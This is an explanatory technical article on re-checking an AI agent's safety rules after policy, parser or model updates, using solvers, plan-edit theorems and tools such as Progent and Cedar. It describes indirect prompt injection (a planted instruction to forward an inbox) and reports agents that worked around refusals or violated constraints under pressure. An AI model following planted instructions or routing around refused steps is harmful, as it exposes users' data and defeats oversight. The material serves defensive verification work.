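# Re-verifying AI safety constraints after a deployed system's policy is updated

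## What is updated, and what has to hold afterwards

Many deployed AI systems work under explicit rules about what they may do. For instance, a language model agent may send email on a company's behalf, but only to certain people and with certain attachments. Re-verification means establishing again, after somebody changes the rules or the software around them, that the system still meets its safety constraints. These are the requirements on behaviour that have to hold in every version. The methods come from the older disciplines of formal verification, which uses logic and exhaustive search to show that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way, and software testing, which runs the program on examples and looks at what happens.

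Rules change after release mainly because nobody can write them all beforehand. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, gave this as the reason for letting robots and software agents revise their own plans in the field, and for checking the plans again after each revision. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, which presents a system that repairs an agent's rules from its failures, argue that language-model agents encounter new requirements from particular applications, shifts in what users do, and attacks that nobody had seen. The rules an agent ships with cover hazards its designers already knew about, such as `rm -rf /`, a command that erases a Unix machine's files. *AutoSpec* (2026) points out that people then have to revise such rules by hand. Some changes have no safety motive. One case in *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions, is an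 edit to the Dyad software that raised a quota of free messages from five to ten.

Teams also replace parts of a system other than its rules. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory policies and searchable document collections among the parts that change while the model's weights stay the same. It recommends checking each release for regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

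### An email agent and its four parts

In an agent that writes and sends email for a company's staff, a language model reads the request and proposes a message to some address. This model is the controller, which chooses actions. In other systems, the controller is a neural network that steers a vehicle, or a finite-state plan. Three more parts sit between the email agent's controller and the mail server. The parser turns the proposal and its surrounding text into a short record with fixed fields. The policy, a set of explicit rules, maps that record to "allow" or "refuse". The enforcement point holds the message until the policy returns a decision, then sends it or drops it.

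Working systems are built this way. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a tool call and a monitor intercepts it. The monitor fills in a record, reading some values directly from the system's state and extracting others with a language model, then evaluates the policy on the record without using a model again. Nguyen and colleagues use records with eight fields, including the actor, the data, the recipient and the authorization. Their parser is a language model instructed to write "unknown" wherever the text does not determine a value.

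The email agent needs only three fields: data (public or confidential), recipient (internal or external) and approval (yes or no). Two values in each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible events. The safety constraint is that the agent never sends confidential data outside the company without approval. Each rule pairs a condition with a decision and applies to every event that meets the condition. Version 1 of the policy has three:

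- R1: allow if the data is public.
- R2: allow if the recipient is internal.
- R3: refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external.

If a permission and a refusal both apply, the refusal wins. If no rule applies, the answer is refusal.

| Event | Data | Recipient | Approval | Rules that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | internal | yes | R1, R2 | allow |
| 2 | public | internal | no | R1, R2 | allow |
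| 3 | public | external | yes | R1 | allow |
| 4 | public | external | no | R1 | allow |
| 5 | confidential | internal | yes | R2 | allow |
| 6 | confidential | internal | no | R2 | allow |
| 7 | confidential | external | yes | R3 | refuse |
| 8 | confidential | external | no | R3 | refuse |

Version 1 allows six of the eight events and refuses events 7 and 8. The constraint forbids only event 8, so the policy is stricter than it has to be, and an employee with a signed approval will eventually complain that event 7 was refused. Allowing event 7 would be an expansion, which is an update that allows something the old policy refused. An update that allows nothing new is a narrowing.

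The two tie-breaking conventions do not yet affect any decision, because version 1 contains no conflict (two rules that apply to the same event and give opposite decisions) and every event matches some rule. If somebody deletes R3, events 7 and 8 match no rule, but the default refusal still stops them. The engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) instead returns "allow" when no rule matches, so the same deletion would release both messages.

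### How a change to one part undoes an earlier check

Edits to the policy are the obvious danger. If somebody deletes R3 and adds a rule that allows every external recipient, event 8 goes out. A policy can also change without anyone editing its text. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to compile a written policy into executable rules, once per version. For the airline policy in its experiments, a small local model produced 10 rules and a hosted frontier model produced 15, but a check at loading time dropped one of the 15. Recompiling the same text with a different model is therefore a policy update and needs to be treated as one.

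Replacing the parser can break the constraint even if every rule stays the same. Suppose the new parser labels a confidential contract as public. Event 8 then reaches the policy as event 4, R1 allows it, and the contract leaves the company even though the rules worked as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also governs tool calls by explicit rules, likewise warns that an incomplete input fact can produce a wrong decision. Nguyen and colleagues, who limit their guarantees to what happens after parsing, tried replacing the model that does the parsing. Their system kept its lead over rival guardrails in average accuracy on allow and refuse decisions. That is reassuring about the design, but a system could keep such a lead even if its new parser mislabelled a handful of contracts that the old one had labelled correctly.

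No rule can detect a danger that depends on something missing from the list of fields, such as whether an outside address belongs to a competitor. Adding a fourth two-valued field increases the number of possible events from 8 to 16, so the old table no longer covers them all.

The usual assumption is that no action can bypass the enforcement point. Zhang and colleagues assume that no action can have an external effect before passing their check. An update that gives the email agent a calendar tool, with its own channel for mailing attachments to invitees, would break that assumption without changing the rules or the parser. Enforcement can also run in stages. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), an "allow" from the stage that assesses meaning is final unless a review requirement is outstanding, in which case the action goes to one more stage. An update that dropped the requirement would silently remove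 that last check.

The controller is the part that changes most visibly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 simulated work scenarios where meeting a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint, with a panel of language models judging their behavior. It compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same scenarios. The share of runs with a serious violation rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The rate fell in five families and rose in four, though only the GPT and Grok changes are clearly larger than sampling noise. In those two families, a good test result for the older model did not show how the newer one would behave.

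Smaller changes to a model carry a similar risk. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that merging adapters (small add-on sets of weights) may invalidate the assumptions under which each was evaluated, and that fine-tuning for one task may change what the model refuses on other tasks. *RADE* (2026) calls static evaluation inadequate for systems whose models, tools and policies keep changing.

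However, replacing the controller does not necessarily affect a check on the policy. *SOCpilot* (2026), a system that verifies a security assistant's action plans, keeps its rules outside the model, so changes to the provider's model do not affect the check as long as the rules stay fixed. How far this protection extends depends on what the original safety argument relied on.

### The problem stated formally

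Let S be the system and C the constraint. S ⊨ C means that S satisfies C, so the constraint holds in every run that S can produce, and a single run that violates C makes the claim false. Gordon uses this notation for plans and their required properties. An update turns S into S′, and the question is whether S′ ⊨ C follows from S ⊨ C.

To establish that a safety constraint still holds after a policy update, one has to show that the update left intact whatever the old argument used, or redo the part it disturbed. Using earlier results to do this is called incremental re-verification.

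For the email agent the argument is short enough to write out. Call a message bad if it carries confidential data to an external recipient without approval. Let α(x) be the record that the parser produces for message x, and π(e) the policy's decision on record e. Three conditions together are sufficient:

1. Policy: π(e) = refuse for every record e that describes a bad message.
2. Parser: if x is bad, then α(x) describes a bad message.
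3. Enforcement: the system sends x only if π(α(x)) = allow.

Suppose the system sent a bad message x. Then the policy allowed the record α(x) (condition 3). But α(x) describes a bad message (condition 2), and the policy refuses all such records (condition 1). The policy can't both allow and refuse α(x), so the system never sends a bad message.

The controller does not appear in these conditions, so a company can replace its language model without re-verifying condition 1. Condition 2 is less secure because it covers every message the controller might write, and in practice a team can only estimate a language-model parser's error rate on a sample. A new controller may phrase things differently, which would make the old sample unrepresentative.

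The argument also works only for invariance constraints, which have the form "this never happens" and which Gordon writes as □¬p. A response constraint has the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", or □(p → ◇q). Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The invariance constraint is that the nearer rover must never deliver data while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The response constraint is that whenever the far rover delivers data, the lander must eventually receive it. If the email agent had to notify the sender after every refusal, the gate described above could not guarantee it, because a gate can stop a message but cannot make the controller write one. A response constraint therefore has to be checked again when the controller changes.

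Satisfying C is also different from preserving the old behaviour. In *Agenra*'s experiments, four revised policies met the condition for preserving the old behaviour but still permitted unsafe sequences of actions. A team that wants both properties has to check each one separately.

### Three grounds for answering yes

The table for version 1 is already an exhaustive check of condition 1. It lists every record, and the only bad one, event 8, meets with a refusal. With eight fields and many values in each, a table soon becomes unmanageable, and an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) can take over. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and other types can be satisfied, and gives an example if it can. The trick is to ask it for a failure:

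∃e: π(e) = allow and e describes a bad message.

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns such an e as a counterexample, a record for which the constraint fails. For the edit that deletes R3 and allows all external recipients, it would return event 8. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such record exists. Zhang and colleagues check queries of this form with the solver Z3 and deploy a policy only when Z3 finds all of them unsatisfiable. They describe this result as a mathematical guarantee, which is accurate for the finite set of records they model. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the language model filled in a record correctly.

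Some constraints concern the order of events, so checking one record at a time is not enough. Model checking handles them by building a finite model of the system's states and the moves between them, then searching every state the system can reach, which Gordon describes as essentially brute force. The model is finite, so the search always ends, but the number of states can be enormous because it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon's two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Even so, by the time she wrote, techniques for shrinking the search had handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Model checking has caught serious errors, including a flaw that would have made a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes worsen the vibrations.

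A search that stops early supports a weaker conclusion than a complete one. *Agenra* reports "no violation" only for the cases its analysis covered and under its assumptions about what tools can return. In a control run limited to a single state, it reported the result as unresolved.

A proof can cover every sequence of shell commands an agent might run, which no finite list can do because the sequences can be any length. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy of 24 rules written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It proves seven invariance constraints, including that data marked secret never enters the agent's context. Each proof works by induction, showing that the constraint holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. A language model drafts the proofs, but Lean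 accepts only valid ones, so the results depend little on the model's reliability.

The theorem applies to abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate layer infers those actions from what a command does to the operating system, and if it misses one, the monitor may allow something the policy forbids. Sistla and colleagues could test this layer but not prove it correct. They generated file workflows for which they knew the correct abstract actions, carried out each step using a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared the monitor's decisions. Similarly, the email agent's policy was checked exhaustively, but its parser was tested only on samples.

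In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violation in 80 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends up to 8.81%. The 80 runs cover 40 scenarios, each worded two ways, and the calculation uses 40 because two runs of the same scenario are not independent. If the true chance of failing in a scenario were p, the chance of seeing no failure in 40 would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5%, the share that a 95% interval leaves in each tail, when p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take roughly 3,700 independent scenarios without a failure. Even then, the bound would apply only to scenarios like those sampled, and Li and colleagues say that their benchmark supports neither general safety certification nor estimates of how often incidents occur in deployment.

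Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. *DoppelVet* (2026), a study of agents that update themselves, examines updates that produce identical evidence for the agent's own verifier but lead to different safety outcomes. Repeating that verifier's test would not distinguish the safe updates from the harmful ones.

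## Updates that cannot break a safety constraint

An update that only removes possible runs of a system needs no new check. If a constraint C holds in every run of the original system S, and every run of the updated system S′ is also a run of S, then C holds in every run of S′. This holds for any constraint. It is hard to know that an update adds no runs, however, because withdrawing a permission can lead an agent to do things it never did before.

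### Edits to a finite-state plan

Gordon worked out which updates are harmless when the controller is a finite-state plan. A plan of this kind has states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition listing the actions that take the agent along it. A run is an endless sequence of actions that begins in an initial state and follows the arrows. Her agents make one small edit at a time to their plans. She calls a type of edit safe for a constraint if it can never turn a plan that satisfies the constraint into one that violates it.

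An agent can make four basic edits: delete an arrow, specialize an arrow's condition by removing some of the listed actions, add an arrow, and generalize a condition by listing more actions.

Deleting and specializing cannot break any constraint that the old plan satisfied. Every step in a run of the edited plan uses an arrow and an action that existed before the edit, so the old plan permitted the same run, and the run therefore satisfies the constraint. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan and carry on without re-verification.

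Gordon argues that deleting an arrow cannot break a response constraint, even if the arrow lay on the path from a trigger to its response. The deletion removes the runs that used the arrow. The remaining runs were already possible before the deletion, and in them a response followed every trigger.

That answer depends on runs being infinite. If the agent performs the trigger and then has no arrow to follow, its history is finite. A finite history does not count as a run, so the theorem does not cover it. Gordon therefore assumes that every edit leaves the plan complete, meaning it always specifies a next state. The agent also has to check that the plan still has at least one run, because a plan with no runs satisfies every constraint but is useless.

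Adding and generalizing are not guaranteed to preserve a safety constraint. A new arrow might carry an action that an invariance constraint forbids. Many additions are harmless, but each one needs checking, and Gordon developed faster algorithms for this.

An agent can also move an action from one arrow to another that leaves the same state. This combines a removal with an addition, and whether it is safe depends on the type of constraint. For invariance constraints, the move is safe if it makes no new state or action reachable. Every action in a new run then already appeared in some old run, and no old run contained the forbidden action. The order of actions may change, but an invariance constraint here concerns only what happens at a single moment. Gordon also proves the converse, that a type of edit that can make something new reachable is not guaranteed to preserve invariance constraints.

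Response constraints can fail even when nothing new is reachable. In Gordon's example, the constraint is □(a → ◇d), so every a must eventually lead to a d. Action b takes the agent from state 1 to state 2. In state 2, action e keeps it there, while action a takes it to state 3, and a d always follows eventually. Now the agent deletes the arrow from state 2 to state 3 and moves a to the loop at state 2. The edited plan permits this run:

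b, a, a, a, a, …

The agent stays in state 2 forever and d never comes. Any type of edit that can create a new endless loop of actions might create one without the response in it, and this applies to all the moves. The edit in the example is also a natural one, because if the nearer rover gets stuck at the lander, a sensible temporary plan keeps it in its delivering state until it is free.

| Edit | Invariance constraints | Response constraints |
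|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow | safe | safe |
| Specialize a condition | safe | safe |
| Move an action, with nothing new reachable | safe | no guarantee |
| Move an action, with something new reachable | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Add an arrow or generalize a condition | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The table applies to a single plan. When several agents keep separate plans and the constraint concerns what they do together, moving an action can break even an invariance constraint. Gordon considers a lander that deletes the arrow from its transmitting state to its receiving state and moves the condition to a loop at the transmitting state. This makes nothing new reachable in the lander's own plan, but the team can now reach a joint state in which the nearer rover is in its delivering state while the lander is still in its transmitting state. The rover's only action there is to deliver,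 and the lander may transmit at the same time, which the invariance constraint forbids. Deleting and specializing remain safe for teams, so each agent can make those edits on its own without anyone rebuilding the joint plan.

### Comparing two policies

A program can compare the new version of a language model's policy with the old one because the policy is explicit, even though nobody can draw the model itself as a handful of states and arrows. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for tool calls, which are an agent's requests to outside functions such as `send_email`. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on their arguments. As in the email agent, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the policy refuses any call that no rule matches.

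Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An update that withdraws a hundred permissions and grants one new one is therefore an expansion. A rewrite that leaves the allowed set exactly as it was counts as a narrowing.

Suppose the email agent's owners add a rule to version 1:

- R4: refuse if the recipient is external and there is no approval.

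Event 4, a public message to an outsider without approval, changes from "allow" to "refuse". Event 8 also matches R4, but R3 already refused it. The number of allowed events drops from six to five (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6). Version 2 allows nothing that version 1 refused, so it still refuses event 8, and the policy condition in the safety argument holds without another check. The conditions on the parser and the enforcement point also still hold because the update changed neither component.

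The wording of an edit does not reliably show its effect. R4 narrows the policy only because refusals override permissions. It refuses the message in event 4, which R1 allows, creating the first conflict in this policy. If permissions took priority, the message would still go out. Adding a permission may also change nothing. A rule that allows every approved message would not release event 7, because R3 would still refuse it. This is why Progent compares the allowed sets rather than the wording.

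Real tool calls take strings and numbers as arguments, which can make A(P) infinite, so Shi and colleagues hand the comparison to the SMT solver Z3. Each rule names a single tool, so only the rules for that tool affect whether the policy allows a call to it. The comparison therefore splits into one problem per tool. For a tool t with arguments v, let Φ(P, t, v) be the formula

no forbidding rule for t matches v, and at least one allowing rule for t matches v.

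The update is a narrowing if, for every tool t,

∀v: Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v).

A counterexample would be a v that satisfies the new formula and violates the old one. The formula contains no safety constraint, so the same comparison covers every constraint that forbids particular calls, including ones nobody has written down, as long as the old policy satisfied them.

### Monotonic confinement

Progent updates its policy while the agent works. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. A language model writes the initial policy from this request alone, and the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a policy that also allows reading email, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack. The solver classifies this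 update as an expansion, so it needs approval. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the next update restricts posting to alice. This update is a narrowing, so it takes effect automatically.

An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the recent messages for the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The instruction might lead the model that writes the updates to propose a rule that allows the forwarding. But the proposal would be an expansion, and the approver could reject it.

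Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approved expansion and the next, the allowed sets form a shrinking chain:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The agent's permissions can't grow unless the approver agrees. The subset test at each update ensures this however badly the language model reasons, provided that every call goes through the policy. Other designs use the same principle. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), adding governance context must not widen what an agent can do, and authority must narrow when it passes from one agent to another.

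The guarantee depends on the first policy, P₀. If P₀ allows a harmful call, every later policy may allow it too. Progent doesn't check P₀ against a stated safety constraint, and Shi and colleagues rely on experiments to assess P₀'s quality.

These experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote policies. A fixed set of rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task.

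| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates on, with human review of the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy accounts for most of the improvement. Monotonic confinement can't explain the drop from 2.5% to 1.0% either, because a system that approves every expansion never uses the solver's result to block anything. Shi and colleagues chose automatic approval to imitate a careless user. Automatically denying every expansion gave a slightly lower attack rate. The 0% rate is based on the assumption that a careful reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address.

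Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. This suggests that asking a person to approve them would be a light burden, although the figure is a share of updates and does not show how many tasks would involve at least one request.

The starting rate of 39.9% also depends heavily on the choice of agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, and they corrected the results of one Slack attack by hand because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successes.

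A low attack rate also does not mean that A(P) is small. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark records a clean run when the agent never proposes the attacker's call, even if the defence would have allowed it. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must raise a standing rent payment to 1,200, and a planted instruction tells it to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. A policy that allows the tool with any arguments permits both calls, so its score depends on whether the agent follows the planted instruction. Sharma and colleagues therefore present unneeded calls directly to the defence at each step of a task and measure the share it allows, giving more weight to more harmful calls.

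### Narrowings that stop the agent from working

A policy that refuses everything is a narrowing of every other policy. It keeps the email agent safe but makes it useless. Gordon similarly points out that blocking a forbidden action at run time doesn't guarantee that the rest of the plan is any good.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, recorded what agents do when a policy is too strict. Sapien is a policy engine that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. On AgentDojo, without any attacks, it refused 54 calls across 388 task runs with four models. The agents found an allowed call after only 17 of those refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of the refusals blocked the step that changes something, such as updating a scheduled payment, and there was no other way to do it. In a typical mistake, a policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel"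 when the database called it "London Luxury".

Agents recovered much better on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, where Gemini 3.8 Flash got past 84% of refusals within one retry. These figures are for policies that a model wrote from scratch, but narrowing an existing policy so that it blocks a call the agent needs would presumably cause the same problem.

Narrowing a policy can also break a response constraint, even though deleting an arrow from a plan cannot. In Gordon's setting, a deletion removes whole runs, including those in which the trigger occurs and the response does not. Suppose a company requires its email agent to answer every customer complaint, and R4 then prevents the agent from sending replies that lack approval. R4 can block the reply, but the complaint still arrives. Tiffany and colleagues accept a similar limit for Sapien, which can block unauthorized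 calls but does nothing if an attacker persuades the agent to give up on its task.

### Narrowings that lead to new sequences

When Progent refuses a call, it normally sends the agent an error message with the reason, followed by the request "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This helps the agent recover from an attack or a mistake. However, the agent would not have received this message under the old policy, and it may respond with a sequence of calls it has never made before, even though the old policy allowed each of those calls.

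Some constraints require actions to happen in a particular sequence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an online shop whose agent must identify a customer before reading any order details. Suppose the policy allows the agent to look up customers by email address and to read orders, and the agent has always looked up the customer first. The shop then narrows the policy by withdrawing the lookup tool. The agent tries the lookup, gets an error message encouraging it to try something else, and reads the order directly. The constraint held before the update and fails afterwards, even though the policy always allowed the agent to read orders.

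Both parts of that hypothetical scenario have happened. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, an agent read a customer's order without identifying her, even though a second language model was checking its output against the shop's rules. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" error, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

The subset argument fails here because A(P′) ⊆ A(P) compares sets of calls, while the system's runs also depend on the controller. An earlier result still holds after the narrowing if it covers every sequence of allowed calls, whatever the controller does, because any sequence of calls from the smaller set was already possible with the larger one. A result that relied on how the agent usually behaved may no longer hold.

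Progent's attack rates describe particular agents, so narrowing a policy could in principle raise them. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that an attacker controls the agent completely, and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They judged that Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote the policies. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, the figure was 64.6% of 212 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. People had to settle the cases that automated checks left open, so these figures are not proofs. But if a policy makes an attack impossible no matter what controls the agent, the attack stays impossible after any narrowing.

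One way to protect constraints on order is to end the run at the first refusal, which Progent offers as an option. Every run under the updated policy is then one that could have happened under the old policy, possibly cut short. Cutting a run short can't introduce a forbidden order, although it can prevent a response. This works only if the agent doesn't see the policy. Sapien shows its policy to the agent, so an update could change the agent's behaviour before the first refusal.

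The other way is to write the order of calls into the policy. Kamath and colleagues' system records past calls and uses an SMT solver to check whether the next one would break a rule such as "identify the customer first". A Sapien policy is a pattern that describes the permitted sequences of calls. For policies like these, a narrowing is an update that permits fewer sequences, so the reasoning behind Gordon's theorem applies again to constraints that forbid a sequence.

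But such policies can be much harder to compare. Sapien's conditions on arguments are ordinary Python functions, which it evaluates only when the agent makes a call, and no program can decide in general whether one such policy permits everything that another does. Progent's rules are less expressive, since each applies to a single call, but a solver can analyze them.

### What approval of an expansion establishes

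Approving an expansion does not ensure that the safety constraint still holds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong request or describe their task ambiguously. After an expansion, the shrinking chain restarts from the larger set, so a mistaken permission becomes part of the baseline for every later comparison. The principle of least privilege in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires explicit authorization for any escalation of an agent's access, but whoever gives that authorization still needs a way to tell whether the new permission is safe.

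A fixed layer of rules above the changing policy can limit the damage from a bad approval. Progent lets an organization add such a layer, and no update to the task's own policy can allow a call that the layer explicitly forbids. Constraints that forbid particular calls therefore survive every approved expansion if somebody writes them into this layer. The protection covers only explicit refusals, because a call that the fixed layer doesn't mention passes down to the task's policy, which may allow it. Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed layer does by itself therefore doesn't follow from their definitions.

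An expansion can satisfy the constraint at the policy level and still weaken the safety argument elsewhere. Suppose the email agent's owners agree to allow event 7, a confidential message to an outsider with approval. They rewrite R3 to refuse only unapproved messages and add a permission for approved ones. The policy still refuses event 8, so the policy condition holds.

But the parser's mistakes now matter more. If the parser records an approval that nobody gave for a confidential message to an outsider, the message reaches the policy as event 7. R3 refused it under versions 1 and 2, whereas the expanded policy sends it. No rule in version 1 read the approval field, and R4 used it only to refuse messages, so the team may never have measured how often the parser wrongly records an approval. It needs to measure this before releasing the update.

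## Checking a changed rule set with a solver

An update that makes a policy allow more events can break a constraint that the old policy satisfied, so the new policy must be checked directly against the constraint. If the policy's rules are explicit, a program can do this by using an SMT solver to search for an event that the policy allows and the constraint forbids. The check uses nothing from the previous version, so it works as well for a complete rewrite as for a small edit.

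### Two expansions of the email policy

The email agent's owners are considering two updates to version 1, both without R4, that would release event 7 (approved confidential mail to outsiders). The approved-mail update is the expansion described earlier:

- R1: allow if the data is public.
- R2: allow if the recipient is internal.
- R3′: refuse if the data is confidential, the recipient is external and there is no approval.
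- R5: allow if there is approval.

The external-mail update keeps R1 and R2, deletes R3 and adds a different permission:

- R6: allow if the recipient is external.

To check either update, the program first describes the events using three true-or-false variables: c for confidential data, x for an external recipient and a for approval. Their eight combinations are the eight rows of the table.

Next, it encodes the rules. The policy allows an event if at least one permission applies and no refusal does. For the approved-mail update, this gives

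(¬c ∨ ¬x ∨ a) ∧ ¬(c ∧ x ∧ ¬a).

The first bracket joins the conditions of R1, R2 and R5, and the second part negates R3′. The first bracket also expresses the default refusal, because it requires some permission to apply. If an engine allows anything that no rule matches, the program would have to drop that bracket. Otherwise, the proof would cover a policy the engine does not enforce.

The last step is to add the negated constraint, which is the forbidden combination itself, and ask the solver whether anything satisfies the result:

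(¬c ∨ ¬x ∨ a) ∧ ¬(c ∧ x ∧ ¬a) ∧ (c ∧ x ∧ ¬a).

The final bracket leaves only one candidate, with c and x true and a false, and that candidate makes the first bracket false. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", and the constraint holds for all eight events.

The external-mail update has no refusals, so its query is shorter:

(¬c ∨ ¬x ∨ x) ∧ (c ∧ x ∧ ¬a).

The first bracket is always true because every recipient is either internal or external. The solver returns "satisfiable" with c = true, x = true, a = false, which is event 8, the message that must never go out.

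| Policy | Events allowed | Event 7 | Event 8 | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6 | refuse | refuse | unsatisfiable |
| Approved-mail update | 7 | allow | refuse | unsatisfiable |
| External-mail update | 8 | allow | allow | satisfiable: event 8 |

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the policy on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" requires more trust in the solver, unless the solver also outputs a proof that a separate program can check.

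In the approved-mail update, R3′ is redundant. No permission applies to event 8, so the default refusal would stop it anyway, and deleting R3′ would leave the set of allowed events unchanged. R3′ is still worth keeping, because two policies that allow the same events today can differ after the next edit. If somebody later adds R6, the policy with R3′ will still refuse event 8, but the policy without it will release the event.

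### Fields with endless values

Eight events hardly need a solver, but one becomes useful when a field can hold any string or number. Suppose the policy reads the raw email address and treats every address that ends in `example.com` as internal, while the constraint counts an address as internal only if it ends in `@example.com`. The solver looks for a string that ends in `example.com` but not in `@example.com`, and it might return `eve@notexample.com`. A tester could try thousands of ordinary addresses without finding one like that.

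The solver might also return `example.com` by itself, which satisfies the formula but is not an address anyone can write to. Such a false alarm means the description of the events is too loose. Adding a formula that defines a legal address fixes this.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Zelkova to do this kind of analysis on its customers' access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Zelkova encodes the policies as formulas for a solver, compares their behaviour and verifies properties. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), the formulas involve strings, regular expressions, dates and IP addresses.

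Zelkova solves a PSPACE-complete problem, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time on the worst inputs. AWS nevertheless runs over a billion solver queries a day, more than 11,000 a second, according to SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, the abstract of a talk on operating the system.

### Comparing two versions in Cedar

AWS later designed a policy language around this kind of analysis. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents the language, in which each rule permits or forbids a principal (usually a user) to perform an action on a resource. The language handles conflicts and unmatched requests as the email agent does. Amazon's AgentCore Policy also applies Cedar to AI agents, translating natural-language instructions into Cedar rules and analysing them.

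Cedar's compiler compares two versions of a policy by building a formula that is satisfiable if one version allows some request that the other refuses. Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on TinyTodo, an example to-do list application. One of its rules lets any user create a list and view the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer replaces the two rules with a single permission that excludes interns, which looks like a harmless simplification.

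The solver finds a request that the two versions treat differently, in which an intern called aaron asks to view the lists he owns. The old policy allows this and the new one refuses it, because the original permission covered two actions and the exclusion now applies to both. Limiting the exclusion to creating lists makes the versions equivalent again. The faulty rewrite only removes permissions, so a check against safety constraints would have passed it, and the mistake would have surfaced only when interns were refused access to their lists.

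The comparison leaves out another TinyTodo rule, which lets administrators do anything. With that rule included, the rewrite would also expand what the rules allow. The old refusal stopped an intern who was also an administrator from creating lists, and without it, the administrators' permission applies.

A similar slip appears in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source version of the tools in 2025. A developer splits one long rule of a photo-sharing application into three shorter ones, and the new refusal for private files locks owners out of their own private photos. The tool classifies each change by running the comparison in both directions:

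| Does the new policy allow anything the old one refused? | Does it refuse anything the old one allowed? | Cedar's result | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent | narrowing |
| no | yes | less permissive | narrowing |
| yes | no | more permissive | expansion |
| yes | yes | incomparable | expansion |

The comparison classifies both updates to the email policy as "more permissive", so it doesn't distinguish the acceptable one from the dangerous one. The example returned with the result may not help either. The external-mail update newly allows events 7 and 8, and the solver can return whichever it finds first. If it returns event 7, the owners see the message they wanted to release and may approve the update. They can add a formula that excludes event 7 and rerun the query, or check the constraint directly.

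### Why Cedar's answers are exact

Cutler and colleagues wanted the translation into formulas to be sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists. Completeness means that every counterexample it finds is a request that could really occur. Decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer.

Cedar limits what its rules can express so that a solver can check them. Rules have no general loops or side effects, can multiply a number only by a constant, and have only basic string matching. A separate program, the validator, checks each rule against a schema, which lists the application's types, fields and actions. Every type then has a direct counterpart in the solver's language. The solver treats the request and the stored data about users and resources as unknowns to fill in.

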